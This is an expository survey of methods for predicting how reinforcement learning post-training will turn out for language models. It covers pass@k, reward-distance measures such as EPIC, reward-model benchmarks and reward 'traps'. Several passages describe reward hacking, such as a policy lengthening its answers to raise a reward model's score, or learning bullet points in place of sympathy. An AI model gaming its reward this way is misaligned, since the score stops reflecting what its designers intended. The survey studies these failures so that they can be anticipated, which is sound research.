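Researchers often assess an initial policy by its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, averaged over all the problems in a test. Two models with a pass@1 of 10% can differ widely in pass@32. A model that solves every problem on 10% of attempts has a pass@32 of 97%, while one that always solves the same 10% of problems and never solves the rest has a pass@32 of 10%.

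Verma advises against estimating pass@k by drawing exactly *k* answers and checking for a success, because the result is too noisy. It is better to draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct answers, and calculate how many of the possible sets of *k* answers contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With 2 correct answers among 16, pass@4 is 1 − C(14, 4)/C(16, 4) = 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%. The same 16 answers can be used to calculate pass@1 and pass@8.

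In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with one billion parameters from scratch and applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to copies saved during pre-training. In the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. Copies with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, both on GSM8K and on the harder problems of MATH. Bansal and colleagues suggest that pass@k might indicate, with little computation, whether reinforcement learning will help.

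The comparison is limited evidence about gains because it relates scores before reinforcement learning to scores after it. Copies saved later had been trained on more text, so they would score higher both times even if reinforcement learning added the same amount to each. A larger model in the same study, with four billion parameters, started and finished higher on MATH than the smaller one but gained no more. However, giving the smaller model 10 billion extra tokens of text rich in mathematics substantially increased its gain.

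Pass@k also could not predict some of the failures, because training from the same saved copy succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. This happened for certain copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens. The GSM8K results above include only runs that made non-trivial progress.

A developer choosing between several starting models may care more about final performance than about how much training improves it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and testing them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Among fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, accuracy before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after it. Fine-tuning for up to eight passes through the examples gave better scores than two passes before reinforcement learning, but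 worse scores afterwards.

Pass@k at a large *k* predicted the outcome better, as did the model's loss on worked solutions held back from fine-tuning, which rises when the model has overfitted. These measurements raised the share of variation explained, or the rank correlation, by up to 0.5.

The evidence for comparing models before any fine-tuning is weaker. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes scoring base models on how well they discriminate between answers. After 200 steps of training on medical questions, the ranking of three Qwen models broadly matched their scores, but a random ranking of three models would be right one time in six.

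### Whether a run learns at all

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested two predictors of whether training gets started: how often a model already produces complete solutions, and whether it has the separate skills a solution requires. The task was to apply two to four operations to a five-digit string, and every problem used both F and G. F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345.

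Qu prepared six versions of each of three small language models, training some only on F and others on F and G separately. Some of each kind were also trained on 100 or 300 worked problems that combined F and G. Qu then gave every version the same GRPO training, with three random seeds.

Before training, nine of the eighteen versions solved at least one of 150 test problems when given 64 attempts at each, and all nine improved. Of the other nine, eight made no progress, but the average success rate of one, a version of Gemma-3-1B, rose from zero to 48%. Qu later found that before training this version had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, a set of 150 problems would include none that the model had solved 64% of the time, so the test set was too small to reliably detect the rare successes that training could reinforce.

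Complete solutions predicted whether a version would improve, but not by how much. One version started at 96% success and gained 3 percentage points, while another started at 19% and gained 68. Qu also warns that a large *k* can make lucky guesses look like ability. On questions with four options, random guessing has a pass@32 of 99.99%.

Performance on each skill separately was a worse predictor. The three versions that had practised F and G separately performed each almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Versions that had practised only F and then seen 300 combined problems almost never performed G correctly on its own, but reinforcement learning raised their success on combined problems from below 1% to between 17% and 40%.

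Qu acknowledges that testing separate skills has not yet been shown to improve on counting complete solutions. The test could still help choose a remedy, since a hundred worked combinations got training started in all three models that knew both operations but had no effect on those that knew only F.

Theory gives some support for emphasizing complete solutions. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when a reward depends only on the outcome, any training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward evaluations to improve significantly on the base model.

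### Which problems improve

If a measure only weakly predicts which problems a model will improve on, the measure may be poor, or the gains may depend mostly on chance. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) separated these explanations by comparing many training runs that started from the same model.

The study used two base models with 1.5 billion parameters each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on a stronger model's long solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was pretrained with a focus on mathematics. Duan tested eight trained versions of the first and ten of the second on up to 1,532 competition problems. Sixteen of these versions were publicly released models trained with reinforcement learning. Duan made the other two by distillation, training the first base model to imitate one of its existing trained versions.

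Each base model usually wrote 256 answers per problem and each trained version wrote 64. The main analysis covered problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. It included 156 problems for the first model and 249 for the second, after Duan excluded problems where the second model often failed to give a final answer in the required form.

A predictor could know exactly which problems tend to improve and still not correlate perfectly with the measured gains, because these also contain sampling error and effects peculiar to each run. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that any advance predictor can be expected to reach. Duan estimated it as follows:

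1. Split the runs into two equal halves and average each problem's gain within each half.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of averages, then repeat for every possible split. The mean of these correlations is *r*.
3. Correct for the fact that each half contains only half the runs. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average over all runs as *R* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*).
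4. Take the square root of *R*.

*R* is the share of the variance in average gains that comes from what the runs have in common. A perfect predictor of that common part would have a correlation of √*R* with the average gains. If *r* is 0.68, for example, *R* is 0.81 and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.90.

For runs with independent origins, the ceiling was 0.89 on the first base model and 0.90 on the second, so different groups using different algorithms had improved many of the same problems. But the pattern of gains depended more on the base model than on the problems. On 152 problems that both models sometimes solved, the two models' gains correlated at only 0.25.

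The measures available before training fell far short of the ceiling. The first five rows of the table show rank correlations for average gains on the 127 and 191 problems that a larger model could solve.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average likelihood of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
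| All measures in one linear model | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Explainable variance captured, gains | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Explainable variance captured, final accuracy | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The likelihood is the probability that the base model assigns to the tokens of a solution written by the larger model. To compare the measures with the ceiling, Duan divided the square of the best correlation by *R*. For the first model, this is 0.52²/0.95², or 0.30, so the best measure captured less than a third of the variance that an ideal predictor could explain. Chance can't explain the shortfall, because the ceiling already accounts for it.

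Final accuracy was about twice as predictable as the gain from training because it includes the model's starting accuracy. The difference was largest on problems that the first base model already solved more than half the time. On those problems, its initial success rate correlated at 0.90 with final accuracy but at −0.79 with the gain, since a problem solved 95% of the time has little room to improve.

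### Using a model that someone has already trained

Different runs improve performance on similar problems, so the results of one run can help predict those of another. Duan predicted each run's gains from those of a single existing checkpoint with a different origin. The average correlation was 0.52 on the first base model and 0.34 on the second, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the advance measures combined. The checkpoint predicted gains better than the combined measures for 17 of the 18 runs, even though Duan had fitted the combination to gains from the run it was predicting.

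These correlations are lower than the ceiling because they are for single runs, whose gains are harder to predict than an average. Depending on the base model, 57% or 67% of the variance in one run's gains was specific to that run rather than due to sampling error. On the first model, averaging the gains of seven other runs raised the correlation to only 0.67.

Part of the checkpoint's advantage was also an artefact of sampling error. A gain is the success rate after training minus the base model's measured success rate. If sampling error makes the base model look too weak on a problem, every trained version appears to have improved there, and the versions' measured gains agree more closely than their true gains. Duan repeated the comparison using separate base-model samples to calculate the gains of the checkpoint and the new run. The checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, but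 they were still higher than those of the best alternative, the larger model's success rate, at 0.28 and 0.21.

A developer who already has a trained version of the same base model can therefore compare the two models' answers on a few dozen samples per problem and rank the problems by the gain. Nobody has such a checkpoint the first time a new base model is trained with reinforcement learning. Duan's results cover only small models and competition mathematics, and mainly problems the base model rarely solved. They do not show whether the pattern holds for problems it never solved, or for a very different reward.

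### Predicting the effect of a new reward

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses policies already trained on other rewards to predict the policy that a new reward would produce. The method relies on a known result about training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy under this penalty can be found by multiplying each answer's initial probability by exp(reward/β), then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

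Adding two rewards therefore multiplies their effects. Suppose the initial policy writes answers A and B equally often. Training on one reward makes A four times as likely as B, and training on another makes it 1.5 times as likely. Training on the sum should make A six times as likely as B, a probability of 86%.

If the new reward is not a known sum of old ones, the tester uses it to score a small sample of answers. A regression then finds the combination of existing policies whose changes in log-probability best match those scores. The coverage score is the share of variation in the new reward that this combination explains on answers left out of the regression. It counts only differences between answers to the same prompt.

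Most of the tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. When the new reward was a weighted sum of old ones, the predicted policy typically achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain from actual training, though the strength of the combination had to be adjusted for some sets of rewards.

Hamidieh and colleagues removed each of 50 trained policies in turn and predicted it from the others. They counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the initial model was. Of the 23 predictions with higher coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with lower coverage.

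No single threshold for the score works in every case. For one group of reward models that largely agreed with each other, coverage was near zero, yet the predictions achieved more than half the gain. Even when coverage is high, the sample can miss rare answers that the new reward scores highly and that training would later exploit, which Hamidieh and colleagues list as a possible cause of failure.

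### Short trial training

A developer with no earlier policies can run a short trial instead. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, used one to estimate which training tasks deserve the most attention. They trained a model on 512 of 17,398 mathematics tasks, then tested both the initial and the trial model on all of them. Each task's score is:

(1 − success rate before) × (success rate after − success rate before)

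A task that rises from 20% to 50% scores 0.24, one that rises from 80% to 90% scores 0.02, and one that declines scores 0. The main run restarts from the initial model and samples high-scoring tasks more often.

With Qwen3-1.7B, the method's best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.05%, compared with 39.67% for equal sampling of all tasks. The method needed 66% of the steps to match equal sampling's best result. There were also gains with a larger Qwen model and on a set of logic puzzles, though each result averages only two runs. Most of the accuracy gain did not depend on the trial, since weighting tasks by the initial model's success rate alone reached 40.84%. However, that weighting needed 86% of the steps to match equal sampling.

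In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks with nearly the same initial success rate, then trained one model on those that had improved more in the trial and another on those that had improved less. The first model did better in all six comparisons, which suggests that a trial can detect something that initial success rates miss.

The trial used 3% of the tasks, but in the study's diagnostic runs it passed through them twenty times. For 512 tasks, that is 10,240 uses of a prompt, or 59% of one pass through the full set, so the 3% figure understates how much training the trial involved. The scores were already close to their final order after fourteen passes, so a shorter trial might be enough. Task success rates after the trial correlated at 0.88 with those late in a full run, but this again compares levels of success, which are easier to predict than gains. Kang and colleagues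 also cite earlier work in which the model that improved fastest at first did not always finish best.

### Estimating difficulty from the task description

When each rollout takes an agent hours, even a few per task may be impractical. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to estimate difficulty from the task description alone. They had a language model generate reasoning about each task, then used smaller models to measure how unpredictable each word was. Their final predictor combined these measurements with features of the description. They estimate that this method uses about 4% as many tokens as ten rollouts per task.

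Researchers tested a predictor of task difficulty on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics and web navigation, using existing results from 497 combinations of model and supporting software. Within a benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was about 0.40 when the predictor had seen other tasks from that benchmark, but only about 0.23 when it had not. Such predictions could help a designer rank new tasks for an existing benchmark by difficulty, but they are weak evidence about the difficulty of a new kind of task.

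Krsteski and Meyer also found that a common way of evaluating such predictors is misleading. It checks how often a successful attempt receives a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. A predictor that rates every task as equally difficult still ranks the successful attempt higher 71.5% of the time, because more capable systems account for more of the successes.

Comparing predicted with actual difficulty may help find faulty tasks once some rollouts exist. One programming task had a success rate of only 9%, although the predictor had rated it about average in difficulty. An OpenAI audit had found that the task's description left out necessary information. A reward based on such a task would penalize competent work. However, Krsteski and Meyer examined only two audited examples.

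A task's difficulty is also different from how much training can improve performance on it. The predictor estimates how hard a task is for many systems, whereas Duan found that gains depend heavily on the base model. Duan had a language model label each problem by topic, number of solution steps, need for a key insight and several other properties. Together, these labels accounted for only 2% of the explainable variance in gains.

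## Does closeness to the intended reward predict a good result?

If the training reward is wrong, a model can improve a great deal on it and still end up worse by the designer's standards. Training a policy on this proxy reward and scoring it with the intended one can reveal the problem, but that requires a full training run and the score can mislead, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A poor score may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward, and a faulty reward can still produce a good score. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the proxy ranks them A, C, B. The trained policy still goes to A, so the error only matters if A later becomes unreachable and the policy chooses C, the worst outcome. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures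 the distance between two reward functions without any training.

### Calculating the distance

Two rewards can look very different and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping. EPIC removes both kinds of difference in three steps:

1. Remove shaping. For a step from state *s* to state *s*′, replace the reward with: reward + γ × (average reward for leaving *s*′) − (average reward for leaving *s*) − γ × (overall average reward). Here γ is the discount factor, and the averages cover randomly drawn actions and next states.
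2. Draw a sample of steps from a chosen "coverage distribution" and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for exactly opposite rewards.

The chain of five squares described earlier shows how the first step works. Here γ = 1 and every pair of squares counts as a possible move. The original reward is 1 for arriving at square 5 and 0 otherwise, so leaving any square earns 0.2 on average. The adjusted reward for moving from square 2 to square 3 is 0 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2. With shaping, the same move earns 1, while leaving square 3 earns 0.2 on average and leaving square 2 earns 1.2. The adjusted reward is also 1 + 0.2 − 1.2 − 0.2 = −0.2. The other pairs match too, so the distance is 0.

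Yet a one-step learner fails on the original reward and succeeds on the shaped one. EPIC measures whether a proxy is correct, so a distance of 0 does not show that the proxy is easy to learn from.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much intended reward a designer loses by using the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the intended reward:

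loss ≤ 16 × *K* × (size of the intended reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

*K* is large if either of these policies often takes steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. The limit shrinks to zero as the distance does, and also holds in environments with different rules, as long as the coverage distribution includes the steps that matter there.

In practice the limit is very loose. Suppose the robot in the chain keeps collecting a reward of 1 for every step that ends on square 5, with γ = 0.99. With two actions and uniform coverage, *K* is 50 and the limit is about 36,000 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 100 in this task, so the limit is informative only if the correlation between the adjusted rewards exceeds 0.9999. The limit also applies only to the best policies, which training usually doesn't reach.

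A large distance from the intended reward does not guarantee any loss in a particular environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, every policy earns the same return, so no proxy can cause a loss.

### Predictions for trained policies

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze where a simulated point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways: by regression on the intended reward's values, from preferences between attempts, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. They then trained policies on each reward with nine random seeds. The table gives each learned reward's distance from the intended reward under three coverage distributions, and the trained policies' average return as measured by the intended reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

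| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
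| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Ranking the four learned rewards by distance gave the same order as ranking them by return in the original maze, whichever coverage distribution the researchers used. But the rewards form two widely separated groups, so the experiment is weak evidence that EPIC can rank proxies that are all fairly good. The preference-based reward was about twice as far from the intended reward as the regression-based one, yet it gave better results after the wall moved.

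Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make the measure fail. It equals the intended reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert policies almost never go there, so when the sample comes from either, Mirage scores as closer to the intended reward than any learned reward does. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. The measure did detect the fault when the sample came from switching between expert and random actions within an attempt, because this takes the point around the wall and then lets it wander.

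### Steps that cannot happen

The averages in EPIC's first step include jumps that no agent can make. In the chain, only 8 of the 25 pairs of squares are possible moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. A hand-written formula may give sensible values for the rest, but a learned reward model was not trained on them, so its output there is arbitrary. Recorded data contain no rewards for them.

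Wulfe and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2022, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from those that can follow the current one. DARD still uses some impossible steps. To adjust the reward for moving from square 2 to square 3, it picks a neighbour of each square and uses the reward for moving from the first neighbour to the second, which may mean jumping from square 1 to square 4. Nyanhongo and colleagues added further averages to cancel shaping more reliably when the sample covers few transitions. They tested whether the distance can be used to identify rewards that come from the same agent, in settings from grid worlds to the game StarCraft II. Identifying such rewards is useful for interpreting behaviour, but the tests do not show that the distance predicts training results.

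*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes fuller use of the environment's rules. One version of the method replaces the reward for each action with the action's advantage over the usual behaviour of some fixed policy. This cancels out shaping and differences in how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of one action. For example, if an action leads to the left or right room equally often, a reward of 2 for the left room and 0 for the right is equivalent to a reward of 1 for either. After rescaling, the distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

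Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance sets upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss for any pair of policies, not only the best ones. A large distance is therefore evidence of danger in that environment. Skalse and colleagues say the method takes little computation, but Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating advantages in a large environment means training a network to estimate values, which can take about as much work as the training the method was meant to avoid.

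All these distances require an intended reward that someone can calculate, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this is rare outside benchmarks. They suggest substituting a reward model trained on a large set of human judgements, or looking for clusters of reward models that agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models learned from the same data, since they may share mistakes.

### When only preference labels are available

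For a language model, the intended reward is usually known only through labels that mark which answer is better. Ranking accuracy is then a cruder version of EPIC. Comparing answers to the same prompt cancels any bonus that depends only on the prompt, and using only their order removes the reward's scale. Like EPIC, ranking accuracy depends on which answers the tester compares.

On most of its 1,865 prompts, *RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model scores the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. To check whether benchmark scores predict performance elsewhere, the study used one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

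The study also trained the same language model with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
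| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, but training with them brought little improvement. Tulu and Llama Instruct are both fine-tuned from the same base model, so they are more closely related than they sound.

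Across all 17 runs, the benchmark score and the result after PPO correlate at about +0.72. Without the three deliberately bad reward models, the correlation is about −0.72. Among the nine reward models that matched the policy in both lineage and prompts, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the result. The benchmark is therefore useful for screening out very bad reward models but, on this evidence, not for choosing between decent ones.

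*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, which tests answers to difficult user requests. The reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

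Some benchmarks are presented as better predictors on little evidence. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong correlation between scores on its test of individual users' preferences and later performance. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO, based on only six reward models and a policy of half a billion parameters. Two unrelated rankings of six models would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper's margins of error are narrow because the test has many questions, but that can't make up for having so few models.

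### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so a tester can check the reasons as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user describes a presentation that went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to use bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

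Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose label accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Training a Qwen3-8B policy on either one steadily raised the reward, but the policy's performance on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

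They then defined a fidelity score, the share of all pairs for which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, prepared the reference reasons and judged whether the reward model's reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3, the correlation with the trained policies' average performance was 0.366 for label accuracy and 0.947 for the fidelity score.

The study does not state how many reward models these correlations cover, but its results suggest seven (RRM-32B and the six in this table). The policy's average performance before training was 53.9.

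| Reward model | Label accuracy | Fidelity score | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

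For these six alone, the correlations are about 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so most of the gap between 0.366 and 0.947 comes from RRM-32B. Fidelity also does better than accuracy among the six on the other two benchmarks, but six models built from two originals are too few to establish how much better. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts lowered its fidelity by more than four points, yet the resulting policy was slightly better. Checking a reward model's reasons looks worthwhile, especially for detecting one like RRM-32B, but many reward models output only a number and give no reasons to check.

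### Choosing an answer and training on a score

Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so an accurate but flat reward can select well yet train slowly. Training also applies the reward repeatedly to answers from a policy that the reward has already changed, so errors can compound.

Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a flaw that the reward model mistakenly scores 0.5 above every other answer. With best-of-16 selection, such an answer would appear among the samples for only 1.6% of prompts. We can estimate the effect of training with the formula given earlier for a penalty of strength β, which multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(reward/β). With β = 0.05, the main setting in the PPO runs of *RewardBench 2*, the best policy under the penalty would write flawed answers about 96% of the time. A real run moves toward that policy but may stop long before reaching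 it.

Ranking accuracy gives this error the same weight as one the policy would never exploit during training. Shang and colleagues point out more generally that accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful, although some do not harm policy gradient training and others help it.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's answers may also differ from its accuracy on the policy's own answers. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model or its relatives, though this alone does not explain the poor PPO results. It recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the top-ranked reward model.

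## Can a reward that leads training astray be found in advance?

A reward can pass most of the checks described so far and still hold training back. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer to a prompt 30% of the time and the best answer 0.1% of the time. The mediocre answer scores 0.6, the best scores 1, and a huge number of wrong answers, each very unlikely, score 0. The reward variance is about 0.076, which is high enough to look healthy. A group of sixteen answers would contain different scores 99.7% of the time. If these scores are the intended ones, ranking accuracy is 100%.

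Yet the first updates favour the mediocre answer. The average reward is 0.181, so the upward push on the mediocre answer's logit is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.181), or about 0.126. The push on the best answer's logit is 0.001 × (1 − 0.181), or about 0.0008, roughly 150 times smaller.

A rising logit does not guarantee a rising probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Shang and colleagues give the rate of change for policies where raising one answer's logit leaves the other logits alone:

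rate of change of π(*y*) = π(*y*) × [π(*y*) × *A*(*y*) − Σ π(*z*)² × *A*(*z*)]

*A* is an answer's advantage, and the sum covers all answers. For the best answer, the first term in the brackets is 0.0008 and the sum is about 0.038, almost all of it from the mediocre answer. The best answer therefore becomes less likely, even though it has the highest score.

With exact gradients, the mediocre answer reaches a probability of 99% after about 190 units of training time. By then the best answer's probability has fallen to about one in 70,000, the variance has dropped to about 0.004, and little gradient remains to undo the change. The reward's slope leads away from the best solution, as in the trap functions from evolutionary computation, but here only because of how the model distributes its answers at the start.

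Scoring the mediocre answer 0 removes the deception but makes the reward nearly flat. The best answer's probability then passes 50% in a little under 1,000 units, whereas with the original scores it would be about one in 400,000 by then. But the reward variance falls from 0.076 to 0.001, and the initial gradient becomes about 120 times shorter. When training uses groups of sixteen samples, about 98% of the groups will not contain the best answer and so will contribute nothing.

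### How long a mediocre answer can hold training back

Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long by comparing training on the intended reward with training on a proxy that differs only in giving the mediocre answer the lowest score. If the best answer starts with probability π, training takes time of at least a constant times 1/π^(14/13) to get close to the best possible reward when it uses the intended reward, and at most another constant times 1/π when it uses the proxy. The difference between the two times grows without limit as π shrinks.

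But the guaranteed ratio between them grows slowly as π shrinks. Ignoring the constants, it is about 1.7 when π is one in a thousand and 2.9 when π is one in a million. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and an initial policy that rarely gives wrong answers. For a mediocre reward of 0.6, their total probability must be between 3% and 6%. The example above is outside this range, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the formula for the rate of change does.

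In a small simulation, the best of five answers scored 1, a mediocre one scored 0.8 and the other three scored −1. The mediocre answer started with a probability of 50% and the best with 5%, 10% or 15%. During training, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there. The stall lasted longer when the best answer started out less likely. When the mediocre answer also scored −1, the policy moved directly towards the best one. Results with sampled gradients were similar.

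Choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would have been a mistake here. When the best answer starts at 5% probability, the variance is 0.82 for the original scores and 0.19 for the altered ones, which trained faster. Shang and colleagues explain that the original reward is slow because its variance collapses as the policy settles on the mediocre answer. Measuring the initial policy gives only the variance before that collapse.

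Lowering the mediocre answer's score can also backfire. In a real network, answers share parameters, so making one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. If the mediocre and best answers pull the parameters in opposing directions, the delay becomes even longer, and the policy may never reach the best answer. If they pull in similar directions, learning the mediocre answer need not get in the way. For extremely similar answers, Shang and colleagues prove that giving the mediocre one the lowest score can prevent the policy from ever getting close to the best. Learning to write a nearly complete proof, for example, may well help the policy reach a complete one. The scores alone do not show whether two answers pull in similar or opposing directions.

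### Which errors in a reward matter

These results imply that some errors in a proxy reward are harmless and a few are useful. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on how fast the intended reward rises.

| Error in the proxy reward | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A poor answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| A poor answer gets a middling score and is initially likelier than the best one | Harmful: training may stall on it |
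| An answer's wrong score is below the policy's average reward | Usually benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer with a wrong score is very unlikely at the start | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score and is initially likelier than the best one | Can be beneficial: removes a trap |

The third row follows from the update formula. An answer that scores below average generally loses probability. In the opening example, where the average is 0.181, mistakenly scoring a common wrong answer 0.1 instead of 0 would slow its decline but not reverse it. Scoring it 0.5 would make it gain probability, even though the best answer still scores twice as much. With exact gradients, the average never falls during training, so an answer that starts below it stays below it.

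The same error can therefore belong in a different row when the model changes. For example, a middling score for a poor answer may stall training if the model often writes that answer, but does little damage if the model rarely writes it.

### Ranking accuracy that ignores harmless errors

Shang and colleagues tested a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy that ignores a reversed pair if the worse answer scores below the policy's average reward on that prompt. Suppose the better answer scores 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. If the policy's answers average 0.5, training will make both answers less likely, so the measure ignores the reversal. It would count the reversal if the average were 0.1. The average is estimated from ten sampled answers per prompt, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

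To test whether this predicts training results, they trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 reward models, repeating every combination three times. The reward model ArmoRM again stood in for the intended reward. They compared each reward model's accuracy with the gain in ArmoRM's scores.

The harm-aware measure usually correlated better with the gain than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model by harm-aware accuracy also typically lost less of the possible improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. The trends were similar with another set of prompts, a different stand-in for the intended reward, and a GPT model as the judge of the final answers. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

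But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so even the best results could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on the answers in *RewardBench 2* was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating reward models reliably remains an open problem. They suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the intended reward, and that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and answers.

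The definition also has a gap, because a reward model that scores every benchmark answer below the average of the policy's own answers gets a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, however badly it ranks the benchmark answers. Not counting a reversed pair as an error makes sense if the better answer is mediocre, but if it is the best answer available, a below-average score drives the policy away from it.

### When partial credit becomes a trap

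The same theory applies to rewards computed by rules. If a prompt sets two requirements, a designer can give half a point for each or a full point only when an answer meets both. Partial credit gives the model more to learn from at first, as it did for the small search agent described earlier, but training can then make mediocre answers that meet only the easier requirement more likely.

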